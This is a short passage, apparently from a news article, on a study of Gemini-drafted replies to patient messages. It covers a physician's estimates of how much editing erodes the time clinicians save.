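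The study didn't time anyone editing the drafts, so it can't show how often editing took longer than writing from scratch. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues report saving about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a draft that needs edits to 75 percent of its text may take longer than writing a new reply, and guesses that the share has to fall below 30 percent before the benefit is substantial. If clinicians insisted on the replies they would have written themselves, they would have to edit more than 75 percent of the text in Gemini's drafts.
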